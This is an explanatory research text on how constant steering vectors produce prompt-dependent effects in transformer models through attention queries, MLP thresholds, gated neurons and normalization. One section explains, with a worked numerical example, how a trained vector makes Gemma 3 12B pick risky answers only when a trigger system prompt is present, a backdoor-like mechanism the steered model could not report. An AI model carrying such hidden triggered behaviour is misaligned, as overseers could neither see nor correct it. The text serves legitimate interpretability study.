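Steering the queries works better than steering the values when the prompt contains the possible answers, and worse when it doesn't. Torop and colleagues suggest that in the multiple-choice format the head can give more weight to one of the answers on offer. They did not measure this, and on Gemma the advantage of queries there was small (86.8% compared with 86.0%). Still, we would expect this pattern from the equations, because a change in the query can only select from what earlier tokens carry, while a shift in the values can add something those tokens lack.

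Luo and colleagues measured the change in attention directly on Llama 3.1 8B. For each head, they found the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention without steering. In contexts of about 250 tokens, this set usually had fewer than 30 tokens. They then added a power-seeking vector to the queries and compared how much attention each head gave these tokens with and without steering at each step of the answer. The tokens lost at least 10% of their attention in 31% of these comparisons, and at least 25% in 10% of them.

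The same vector also caused errors in arithmetic problems unrelated to power. In one problem, Ashley's pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip. The steered model replied that it could not solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was missing. Across 100 problems, the steered model wrongly reported that necessary information was missing in 11% of its answers.

Luo and colleagues then removed the parts of the vector that move attention away from the most-read tokens, in the 20% of heads where this movement was strongest. False claims of missing information fell to 1%, and accuracy rose from 53% to 70%. The power-seeking score barely changed, from 2.50 to 2.43. These results are good evidence that the lost attention caused many of the errors. They also show that a constant vector can have a specific effect on a prompt without containing any information about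 it. Nothing in the vector refers to pizza or prices, but on this prompt the head stopped reading the token that gave the price.

When they instead tried to keep all the attention weights unchanged, most of the steering effect disappeared. Removing the directions that account for 20% of the variation between keys was enough. So the vector needs to change the attention weights to work, but some of its changes only do harm.

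### How a trigger can switch a constant vector on

A numerical example shows how the same mechanism could produce an if-statement. Suppose a head at the last token puts 2% of its attention on a trigger token, and the other tokens contribute nothing to the log-odds of a risky answer against a safe one. If the head put all of its attention on the trigger, the trigger's value would add 5 to these log-odds. At 2%, it adds 0.1, which is too little to matter.

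Now add a steering vector whose query part matches the trigger's key, so that it raises the trigger's score by 4 and leaves the other scores alone. The trigger's weight becomes

0.02 e⁴ / (0.98 + 0.02 e⁴) = 1.09 / 2.07 ≈ 0.53

Its value now contributes 0.53 × 5 ≈ 2.6 to the log-odds. On a prompt without the trigger, no token's score changes, so the attention weights stay the same and the vector has no effect through this head.

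The vector can also shift the log-odds directly, through the value path or the residual stream. Suppose this shift is a bias of −1 on every prompt. The log-odds of the risky answer are then 2.6 − 1 = 1.6 with the trigger and −1 without it. The model chooses the risky answer with the trigger and the safe one without it, although the experimenter added the same vector in both cases.

The behaviour also depends on the vector's strength, α. In the table, the direct shift and the addition to the trigger's score both grow in proportion to α.

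| Added to the trigger's score | Trigger's attention weight | Log-odds of risky answer, with trigger | Log-odds of risky answer, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 53% | 1.64 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 89% | 2.96 | −1.50 |

At low strength, the vector makes the risky answer slightly less likely even when the prompt contains the trigger. The exponential has barely raised the trigger's weight, while the direct shift grows in proportion to α from the start. A first-order approximation around the unsteered model would extend this downward slope and predict log-odds of about −0.5 in the row where the score rises by 4, but the actual value is 1.64. A vector can therefore look like a constant bias against risk in tests at low strength and still produce behaviour that depends on the trigger at higher strength.

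Unlike in the example, keys in a real model are never exactly alike, so the vector would also change the attention somewhat on prompts without the trigger. The mechanism works only if some head in the frozen model has keys that distinguish the trigger from other tokens, the trigger's value in that head pushes towards the desired behaviour, and a single vector can produce the right query. Training can search for such a vector, but it cannot create keys or values that the model does not already compute.

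The effect also depends on the trigger's starting weight. If the head gave it 0.2% of its attention instead of 2%, raising its score by 4 would bring it to about 10%, and its value would add 0.5 to the log-odds instead of 2.6. In a long prompt, attention is spread over more tokens, so we might expect vectors that act through the queries to have less effect.

Luo and colleagues found such a decline when they steered Llama 3.1 8B to put its answers in quotation marks and varied the length of the context. When they steered the queries, compliance fell from 88.5% at about a thousand tokens to 36.4% at sixteen thousand. When they steered the whole attention input, which also shifts the values, compliance fell only from 89.6% to 65.8%. The smaller drop is consistent with a value shift that does not depend on how many tokens share the attention. But they tested one formatting task on one model and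 did not isolate the two paths.

### The trigger experiment

The closest real case to this example is the vector that Wang and colleagues trained to make Gemma 3 12B take risks only after a trigger. They trained it on multiple-choice questions with one risky and one safe option, where the correct answer was the risky option if a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. They used four triggers, all of them system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's question. They always added the vector to the output of the MLP in layer 22, at the last token before the model's answer.

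Accuracy was close to 100% on trigger examples of the same kind that were not used to train the vector. To achieve this, the steered model had to use both the trigger and the content of the options. Simply making the letter A or B more likely would not have worked, because the order of the two options was random. Always favouring the risky option would also have failed, because the training required the safe option when the trigger was absent.

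Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation like the one in the example. Some value vectors at the trigger may happen to point in a direction that represents risk. The trained vector would then only need to produce queries that match the keys at those positions.

To test whether the queries matter, they ran the base model and the steered model on the same prompts. They then replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with the base model's, from layer i to the last layer, for different values of i. When they replaced the queries in all layers, the triggered behaviour disappeared, as measured by the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers.

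The vector is added only at the last token, and earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the keys and values of the earlier tokens are the same in both runs. Putting the base model's queries back restores the original attention scores for every earlier token. The vector is still in the residual stream, where the MLPs can respond to it, but the behaviour does not appear without the altered queries. This rules out a constant shift in the logits, and also any explanation in which the MLPs at the last token produce the behaviour alone.

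The patch does not show which tokens the altered queries read. The proposed explanation is that they read the trigger, but the last token may also need to read the options to get the letter of the risky one, and replacing the queries would interrupt that too. Alternatively, the base model may already have brought information about the trigger to the last token before layer 22. MLP neurons could then combine this information with the vector, and queries in later layers could depend on the result. In that case, the behaviour would require attention, but its dependence on the trigger would come from the neurons.

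A more precise test would restore only the scores for the trigger's tokens and leave the rest of the steered attention pattern in place. If the trigger explanation is right, the model should choose the safe option again. Another test would keep the steered attention weights but replace the trigger's values with those of an ordinary token. Wang and colleagues report neither test and call their evidence "preliminary".

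Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model trained to respond to a trigger can report that it has one. On questions about this, both the steered model and a model fine-tuned with LoRA did worse than the original model. So the near-perfect accuracy applies only to choosing between options in the trained format, and the model did not acquire any knowledge of the trigger that it could state.

Changes in attention do not explain every case of steering. *What Drives Representation Steering?* found that freezing attention patterns barely weakens refusal steering, which suggests that the vector acts through other paths. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning worked equally well when the researchers inserted it after a layer's attention instead of before it, so it did not need that layer's attention.

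## Third view: the vector pushes neurons across their thresholds

Even when a vector does not change what attention reads, its effect can depend on the prompt, because the same push can switch an MLP neuron on for one prompt and leave it off for another.

### A fixed push on a neuron

In a plain MLP, neuron j first computes its pre-activation, zⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ. It then adds φ(zⱼ)dⱼ to the residual stream, where φ is the nonlinear function and dⱼ is a fixed vector, the neuron's output direction. If we again leave out normalization, adding αs to h shifts the pre-activation by δⱼ = αwⱼ · s, which is the same on every prompt. The MLP's output changes by

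Σⱼ [φ(zⱼ + δⱼ) − φ(zⱼ)] dⱼ

This does depend on the prompt, because the prompt sets every zⱼ.

The simplest φ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose the vector raises a neuron's pre-activation by 2. If the prompt alone gives a pre-activation of −5, the vector raises it to −3 and the output stays at zero. A pre-activation of −1 becomes 1, so the output rises by 1. A pre-activation of 3 becomes 5, so the output rises by 2.

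With two such neurons, the same vector can have opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose the first neuron adds its output to the log-odds of "yes" against "no", the second subtracts its output, and the vector raises both pre-activations by 2. The log-odds then rise by 2 on a prompt that puts the pre-activations at 3 and −5, and fall by 2 on a prompt that puts them at −5 and 3.

Neither neuron crosses its threshold in this example. The prompt alone determines which neuron is on, and only a neuron that is on passes the shift along. As long as no neuron crosses its threshold, the change in a ReLU layer's output is exactly proportional to α and is identical for any two prompts that switch on the same neurons. When a neuron does cross, the change is no longer proportional to α, and the vector can start a computation that would not otherwise occur.

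A neuron can also implement the if-statement from the trigger experiment. Suppose its pre-activation is −4 on an ordinary prompt, a trigger in the prompt adds 3, and the steering vector adds 3α. At α = 1, either the trigger or the vector alone brings the neuron to −1, which leaves it off, but both together bring it to 2, which switches it on. The neuron implements the if-statement only when α is between 1/3 and 4/3. Below that range it stays off, and above it the neuron switches on with or without the trigger. In the attention example, the head had nothing to respond to in a prompt without the trigger, however strong the vector was. So if a triggered behaviour spreads to ordinary prompts as the strength grows, that is some evidence that neurons produce it rather than attention.

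The neuron can only respond to a trigger that attention has already brought to its position. Given the query experiment, this threshold mechanism could be only part of the explanation for the vector that Wang and colleagues trained.

Most current models use smoother functions than the ReLU. GPT-J uses GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Llama and Qwen models use SiLU, which is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The table shows how much a shift of 2 changes the output of each function.

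| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 → −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.11 |
| −1 → 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 → 5 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

SiLU follows the same pattern, but its threshold is a gradual bend. Its slope is about 0.07 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.93 at 1, so the effect of even a very small vector varies with the exact pre-activation. SiLU also dips to about −0.28 near z = −1.3 and returns towards zero as z decreases further, so an upward push on a neuron far below its threshold slightly lowers its output.

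A theorem on networks that learn only their biases shows that moving thresholds can achieve a lot in principle. A steering vector has less freedom, because an MLP usually has several times as many neurons as s has entries, so s cannot set each δⱼ independently.

### Gated neurons

In a gated MLP, a neuron computes SiLU(g · x)(u · x), where x is the MLP's input and g and u are fixed weight vectors. Write G = g · x and U = u · x for the two factors without steering, and γ = αg · s and μ = αu · s for the shifts that the vector causes. With steering, the neuron computes SiLU(G + γ)(U + μ), so its output changes by

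[SiLU(G + γ) − SiLU(G)] U + SiLU(G + γ) μ

The first term is the change in the gate multiplied by U, which comes from the prompt. The second is the constant μ multiplied by the steered gate, which also depends on the prompt.

Here the effect can vary without any threshold at all. When the gate is wide open before and after steering, SiLU(z) is close to z, and the change is approximately

γU + μG + γμ

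Only γμ is the same on every prompt. The cross terms γU and μG each multiply a constant shift by a linear function of the prompt. A plain neuron that was on both before and after steering would pass on the same shift on every prompt.

Now suppose the vector opens a closed gate by raising G from −4 to 4, and μ is zero. SiLU(−4) is about −0.07 and SiLU(4) is about 3.93, so the neuron goes from multiplying U by almost 0 to multiplying it by almost 4. On three prompts where U is 2, 0 and −1, the vector changes the neuron's output by 8, 0 and −4.

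Since U = u · x and the neuron writes along its output direction d, the steered neuron adds about 3.93 (u · x) d to the residual stream, which is x multiplied by the matrix 3.93 duᵀ. The model's weights already contained this matrix, but the closed gate kept it out of use. If the vector opens k such gates, the model applies the sum of k such matrices to the prompt's activations. A constant vector can therefore switch on a linear map of the prompt's activations if training has already put a useful map behind gates that the vector can open.

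### Function vectors

The main evidence that a fixed vector can trigger a computation comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* by Todd, Li and colleagues (2023). If a prompt lists ten words, each paired with its opposite, and then a new word, a language model will often answer with the new word's opposite. Performing a task based on examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Todd and colleagues looked for a vector that represents the task and could replace the examples.

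"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" first averaged the output of each attention head at the last token over 100 prompts with correct examples. It then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task. On these prompts, it replaced one head's output at a time with that head's average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. It ranked the heads by their average increase over many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of the averaged outputs of the top heads, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J and 100 out of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

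They tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
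| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers. On 34 further tasks, the vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B without examples. They also worked in ordinary text. When GPT-J completed the phrase 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX have plain MLPs and Llama 2 has gated ones, so the effect does not require gating.

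One vector thus gives a different answer to each query, but it could still be adding a constant shift to the logits. The shift could make all capital cities more likely, and the model's existing association between South Africa and Pretoria could determine which one it names. Consistent with this, when Todd and colleagues decoded the capital-city vector directly into tokens, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid.

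Their measurements on individual prompts show that the vector does more than shift the log-odds between two tokens by a constant amount. On a query about South Africa, it raised the log-probability of "Pret", the first token of Pretoria, by 4.7 and that of "London" by 1.3, so the log-odds of "Pret" over "London" rose by 3.4. On a query about Syria, "London" rose by 2.2, so a constant shift would have raised "Pret" by 5.6. But the largest increase for any token on that query was 4.9, for "Damascus".

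Todd and colleagues also built new vectors that decode to the same tokens as the originals. On antonyms, the original vector scored 48.2%, and a new vector that matched only its 100 most likely tokens scored 4.8%. A vector that matched the whole vocabulary scored 39.6%, but this is a weak test of whether decoded tokens are enough. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a vector that matches every token's probability can hardly differ much in direction from the original.

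### The argument from antonyms

Todd and colleagues also give an argument that some tasks are impossible for a constant offset. Suppose adding v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small". Since "big" is also the opposite of "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big":

big + v = small and small + v = big

Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2v = big, so v must be zero, and "big" and "small" would have the same vector. The same argument applies to any task that returns to its starting point when repeated. For example, an offset that moves each day of the week to the next would have to satisfy 7v = 0.

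Function vectors nevertheless work on such tasks. A single vector for "next item" made GPT-J answer "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". The vector for "previous item" produced "Saturday", "November" and "y" for the same inputs.

The equations are stricter than necessary, because the right word only has to score higher than the others. Suppose that after "big" the unsteered model already scored "small" above "big", and after "small" it scored "big" above "small", but both times an unrelated token scored highest. A constant shift that raised the scores of all adjectives could then produce both antonyms. The argument still holds for logits if the unsteered model repeats the query word, because the vector must then raise the log-odds of "small" against "big" after "big" and lower them after "small", which no constant shift can do. In Todd and colleagues' printed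 examples, the unsteered GPT-J usually repeated the query word, although it answered "Tuesday" after "Monday".

Two ReLU neurons are enough for a constant vector to swap "big" and "small". Suppose "big" is m + c and "small" is m − c, where m is the meaning they share and c is a direction of length 1 at right angles to m. One neuron has the pre-activation c · x − 5 and the other has −c · x − 5, so without steering both are off for either word. A vector that raises both pre-activations by 5 makes the first neuron output 1 on "big" and the second output 1 on "small". If the first writes −2c and the second writes +2c, then "big" becomes m + c − 2c = m − c, and "small" becomes m − c + 2c = m + c. The vector only cancels the −5 that kept the neurons off. A gated MLP could do the same with one neuron that writes −2(c · x)c once its gate is open.

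### Why late layers matter

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work best when added in early and middle layers. Accuracy drops sharply when the vector is added about two thirds of the way through the network, and on most tasks it stays near zero for later layers. In Llama 2 70B the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. They conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in the middle layers. If it acted by simple addition, it should work as well from a late layer as from an early one, because the residual stream would carry it to the output from either.

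GPT-J's accuracy depended much less on the layer when the answer was one of the words in the prompt, as in picking the fruit from a list. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), which extracts a separate vector from each prompt, also describes a peak about a third of the way through the model and a sharp fall after it.

A vector of fixed size might also fail in late layers because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so the vector makes up a smaller part of it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) partly tests this on 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nadaf computed a new contrastive vector from each layer's activations and tried strengths from 0.5 to 5. The best layers were still early, between 2 and 8 in models with 32 or 42 layers, so size alone is less likely to explain the drop.

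Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, suggest another reason why a vector added in late layers may fail. By then the model has already computed much of its answer, which may favour a different token, and adding a vector cannot erase that computation. In their experiments on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, replacing the whole residual stream at the last token tended to work better in late layers than adding a function vector.

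### Later tests of function vectors

Nadaf's results support the claim that one vector can make a model perform a task across many inputs and models. Accuracy across the six models ranged from 82% to 98% on past tenses and from 85% to 100% on plurals. A vector extracted with one phrasing of a task usually worked with other phrasings. These are the best results over all layers and strengths, so they show what tuning can achieve. Some vectors with accuracy above 90% did not correspond to any coherent set of tokens when Nadaf projected them through the output matrix. He takes this as evidence that the vectors encode instructions for a computation, though the output matrix is often a poor guide to what an early layer represents.

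He also found that the vectors worked best on tasks that the model could already partly do without examples or steering. Accuracy with the vector and accuracy without it had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. We would expect this if the vector activates existing computations by pushing neurons across their thresholds, but we would also expect it under most other accounts of steering, because the weights are frozen in all of them.

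The choice of heads seems to matter less than the original method implies. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-J with a different way of choosing heads and building vectors. On the task of naming a country's language, the two methods shared only two of their top ten heads, but the vectors from both transferred the task to some extent.

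Other work has found tasks where a single vector fails. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested task vectors, which replace the residual stream at the last token with the state from a prompt with examples. They combined tasks with their inverses. In one combined task, Llama 7B had to switch the case of each letter.

| Task (Llama 7B) | Ten examples | Task vector |
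|---|---|---|
| Lower case to capitals | 100% | 91% |
| Capitals to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions mixed | 100% | 55% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

On the mixed task, the vector produced the right letter but got the case right only about half the time. It also did worse than examples on mixed translation and on mixed grammatical tasks such as present and past tense. Antonyms and copying were exceptions.

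Dong and colleagues explain this with a theory that the vector acts like a single example, so the model can apply only a matrix W of rank one. Every output of W lies on the same line. If Wx = y and Wy = x, then x and y both lie on that line. Since applying W twice to x returns x, y must equal either x, which is copying, or −x, which could describe antonyms.

The theory fits the results, but it describes transformers with a simplified linear attention and no MLPs. It also leaves out the fact that a residual stream keeps x and adds Wx to it, which the two-neuron example relies on. With W = −2ccᵀ, which has rank one, x + Wx swaps any two words that differ only along c. If letter case is such a direction, a rank-one map could swap upper and lower case. The failure on capitals therefore shows that this vector did not trigger such a computation, but another vector might.

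Classification is also difficult for function vectors. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) tested them on eight benchmarks, including sorting news by topic and judging film reviews. Function vectors raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B only from 63.5% to 66.8%, compared with 82.7% for 30 examples in the prompt. The paper's new method reached 75.5%. It adds Wh to the residual stream h at the final layer, where W is a matrix fitted to predict the effect of the examples. A constant added this late could not trigger any computation, so the method has to supply the linear map itself.

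Yanaka and Yamamoto's vectors for finding the negative word in a sentence reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. However, the answer was always "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector that only made these tokens more likely could have done well. Their vectors for finding which part of the sentence the negation applies to reached between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format. The answer to this second task depends more on the sentence and is often several words long, and the experiment does not show which of these caused the difficulty.

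Function vectors failed altogether in one set of experiments on Gemma 3 models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) suggests that Gemma 3's normalization and growing residual stream may require a larger vector. The failure would then be a problem of scale, and would not mean that Gemma 3 lacks the computation. Nadaf tuned the vector's strength in Gemma 2 and succeeded, which is consistent with this explanation.

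For some tasks, a constant offset may be nearly enough to produce the answer. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer can learn to recall facts by adding a task vector to the query's vector. For example, adding a "capital of" vector to the vector for "Japan" would give roughly the vector for "Tokyo". The paper shows a similar geometry in GPT-2 and limits its claim to facts with one-token answers. This theory is consistent with the argument from antonyms, because the capital-city task never requires mapping a capital back to its country. But the figures for South Africa and Syria suggest that even the capital-city vector in GPT-J does more than add an offset.

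### Thresholds or another nonlinearity

Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers nonlinear computation after the point where they add it. That computation could happen in attention, which is also nonlinear, so none of this evidence shows that MLP thresholds are responsible.

In their prompts, the query word comes before the last token, where they add the vector. Earlier layers may already have computed several facts about "big" at its own position, including its opposite. The vector could then change the last token's attention queries so that attention copies the opposite instead of the word itself. This would give a different answer for each query word and allow "big" and "small" to swap. Adding the vector in late layers would fail, because few attention layers would remain to do the copying. The results so far fit this explanation as well as the neuron one, and a model could use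 both. For example, attention might bring "big" to the last token, and neurons that the vector has switched on might then turn it into "small".

Nadaf's comparison of model families suggests that the explanation may differ between models. He projected the residual stream through the output matrix after steering to see whether the correct answer was visible in the middle layers. In Mistral, the vectors often made the answer visible for tasks where it had not been visible without steering. In Llama and Gemma, they had almost no effect on this measure, although steering worked equally well. All three families have gated MLPs, so the presence of gates cannot explain the difference.

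We could distinguish the explanations by adding the antonym vector in two runs, one with every MLP gate held at its unsteered value and the other with the attention patterns held fixed. If the antonyms disappear only in the first run, the vector's effect depends on changes in the gates. Todd and colleagues ran neither test, and the more direct evidence for the MLP's role comes from the second-to-last-layer vector in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*.

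## How normalization makes the size of the shift depend on the prompt

In a real model, attention and MLP layers receive a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and the scale depends on the activations already there from the prompt. The size at which the steering vector reaches these layers therefore varies between prompts. We left normalization out of the equations for attention heads and neurons, in effect assuming that this size is constant.

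### What happens to the added vector

RMSNorm turns a residual stream x with d entries into

N(x) = γ ⊙ √d x / ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and γ is a vector of trained weights. With steering, this becomes

N(x + αs) = γ ⊙ √d [ x / ‖x + αs‖ + αs / ‖x + αs‖ ]

The model divides the steering vector by ‖x + αs‖, a length that depends on x. It also divides the prompt's own content by this length instead of ‖x‖, which usually makes that content smaller than it would be without steering.

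Suppose αs has length 20 and is orthogonal to x. If x has length 50 on one prompt, the sum has length √(50² + 20²) ≈ 53.9. After normalization, but before the multiplication by γ, the vector's component is 20/53.9 ≈ 0.37 of the activation's total length, and the component from x is 0.93, down from 1 without the vector. If x has length 200 on another prompt, the vector's component is only 0.10 and the component from x stays at almost 1. After normalization, the same vector is therefore nearly four times as large on the first prompt as on the second.

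The angle between x and s also matters, because

‖x + αs‖² = ‖x‖² + 2α x · s + α²‖s‖²

When x has length 50 and the added vector has length 20, the vector's share of the normalized result, meaning its length divided by the length of the sum, depends on the angle between them. If their cosine is 0.5, the vector's share is 0.32. If it is −0.5, the vector's share is 0.46, and the share of the prompt's content, x, grows to 1.15 because the sum is shorter than x.

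Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing and adds a trained constant at the end. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ both change the direction of s, but in the same way on every prompt. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these linear steps can be folded into neighbouring layers. The division is the only step that cannot be folded away, and the only one whose effect on s depends on the prompt.

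The added term αs / ‖x + αs‖ therefore always points the same way, and only its size varies. The total change in the normalized activation also includes the rescaling of x, so its direction can vary a little. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the Jacobian of RMSNorm without γ as

(√d / ‖x‖) (I − xxᵀ / ‖x‖²)

For a small shift, normalization divides αs by the size of x and removes whatever part of αs lies along x. If s is orthogonal to x, the resulting change points in the same direction as s. If their cosine is 0.5, the change points 30 degrees away from s. This difference in direction would be negligible for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, whose cosine is typically about 0.016, but steering vectors computed from activations are not random and may have a larger cosine with x.

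### From a difference in size to a difference in behaviour

A later nonlinearity can turn a difference in the size of the shift into a qualitative difference, such as whether a neuron is on or off. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −2 from the prompt's content plus ten times the vector's share of the normalized activation. When x has length 50, the pre-activation is 3.7 − 2 = 1.7 and the neuron is on. When x has length 200, it is 1.0 − 2 = −1.0 and the neuron is off. Similarly, if the vector raises a trigger's score in an attention head by ten times its share, a trigger that started with 2% of the attention ends with 45% when x has length 50 and 5% when x has length 200. The two prompts could be alike in everything else that the neuron or the head responds to.

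Adila and colleagues extend their first-order formula for a gated MLP to include normalization. They first multiply the shift by the Jacobian of the normalization, which also depends on the prompt. The formula is meant for small shifts, because its error grows with the square of the shift's size. When x has length 50, a first-order approximation gives our vector of length 20 a share of 0.40, close to the true 0.37. For a vector of length 100, it gives 2.0, but the true share is 0.89.

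Normalization also undoes two of the exact results about attention. Without it, shifting all the keys equally has no effect, and the value path adds the same constant on every prompt. With it, each position j receives αs divided by its own ‖xⱼ + αs‖. The key shift is then larger at positions where the residual stream is short, so it no longer cancels in the softmax. The value path contributes

√d αs_v Σⱼ ãᵢⱼ / ‖xⱼ + αs‖

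The shift in the head's output (with γ absorbed into s_v) depends on where the head reads. The differences between positions can be large. Baroni and colleagues note that in GPT-2, activations at the first token and at end-of-text tokens consistently have higher variance than elsewhere. A head that attends mostly to the first token would therefore pick up little of the value shift.

Even a vector added after the last layer does not shift the logits by exactly the same amount on every prompt, because the final normalization still follows it. Let ℓ(x) be the log-odds between two tokens without steering. With RMSNorm, the steered log-odds are

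[‖x‖ ℓ(x) + αk] / ‖x + αs‖

where k depends on the vector and the two tokens but not on the prompt. In the example with x at length 50, steering multiplies the existing log-odds by 0.93. Suppose the vector then adds 0.5. A prompt that started at 0 ends at 0.5, but one that started at 10 ends at about 9.8. So normalization alone can make a vector raise the log-odds on one prompt and lower them on another, which a linear readout can't do. This hardly matters for what the model writes, since the favoured token's probability is above 0.999 at both 10 and 9.8. It does matter for an experiment that counts the sign of each change in logits.

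### Very strong vectors erase the prompt

Dividing the numerator and denominator by a positive α gives

N(x + αs) = γ ⊙ √d (x/α + s) / ‖x/α + s‖

As α grows, x/α goes to zero and the normalized activation tends to γ ⊙ √d s/‖s‖, which does not depend on the prompt. The table shows how quickly this happens when s is orthogonal to x.

| Length of αs | Vector's share, x of length 50 | Vector's share, x of length 200 | Prompt's share, x of length 50 | Prompt's share, x of length 200 |
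|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

After normalization, the vector's size differs most between the two prompts at intermediate strengths, because a very weak vector is small on both prompts and a very strong one makes up almost all of the normalized activation on both.

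Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole transformer. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes that the vector added to the residual stream is non-zero at every position. (For LayerNorm, its entries must also not all be equal, or the mean subtraction would remove it.) As α → ±∞, the logits then converge to

W N(±s)

where N is the final normalization and W the output matrix. To prove this, they write the last residual stream as x + αs + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of everything that later layers add. Each of those layers reads a normalized input of fixed scale, so its output stays below some bound however large α becomes. The term αs has no such bound and eventually outweighs the rest.

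The limit is the same whichever layer the vector is added to, because it depends only on the vector's direct effect through the output matrix, not on attention or the MLPs. The argument applies to each position separately, so it also holds when the vector is added only at the last token. Later layers can still use information from the unsteered prompt at that position, but what they add is bounded too.

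In this limit the model produces the same distribution over next tokens on every prompt, so its behaviour is no longer conditional. The vector is still not acting as a constant bias on the logits, because a constant bias would preserve the differences between prompts. If the steered logits are always L and the original logits are F(x), the vector's effect on a prompt is L − F(x), which varies between prompts exactly as much as F(x) does.

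The proposition implies that cross-entropy should stop rising with α once the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this and found that cross-entropy levelled off at large positive and negative α. The tokens that dominated at α = 200 also tended to match the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy or "cardiovascular" for medicine. Both findings fit the proposition, but a plateau in average cross-entropy does not show that the outputs on different prompts have become identical. Comparing the next-token distributions across prompts at the same large α would test that directly.

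Experimenters have to search for a good strength for the added vector, because most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall as strength increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest stopping the search at the strength where the output becomes effectively independent of the prompt.

The proposition does not apply to a vector added before the model normalizes a layer's output, such as Wang and colleagues' trigger vector in Gemma 3. If m is the MLP's output, the residual stream receives N(m + αs). If αs has length 20 and is orthogonal to m, it is 0.89 times as long as m + αs when m has length 10, and 0.45 times as long when m has length 40. Raising α pushes N(m + αs) towards a fixed vector of limited size. A very strong vector can therefore overwrite what that MLP computed for the prompt, but it does not change the information about the prompt in the rest of the stream.

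### Setting the strength relative to the residual stream

The vector's effect depends on its size relative to x, so the number α means little by itself. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how this can mislead a comparison between models. They steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. The length of their contrastive vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual stream's length, with no clear relation to model size. When they used the same raw coefficient in each model, steering seemed to work better the larger the model was.

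The trend was no longer significant when Wu and colleagues measured strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate rise remains possible. The trend also lost significance with raw units and a fixed layer and strength when they compared the target concept's log-probability with that of a control concept, so the unit of strength was not the only cause.

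Other researchers now also relate the strength of the added vector to the length of the activations. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, adds the same vector on every prompt and reports its length divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) rescales each vector to the length of the layer's mean activation. Both methods still add a constant vector, so the shift after normalization is smaller on prompts where the residual stream vector is unusually long.

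Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, instead scale the vector to each token's own activation. If ŝ is s rescaled to length 1, and c is the chosen fraction, they replace x by

x + c‖x‖ŝ

If s is orthogonal to x and scaled to c times the length of x, its share of the normalized activation is c/√(1 + c²), whatever the length of x. With c = 0.4, the added vector has length 20 on one of our prompts and 80 on the other, so its share is 0.37 on both. The shares are equal at the next normalization, but they can differ again afterwards because other layers add outputs of different sizes.

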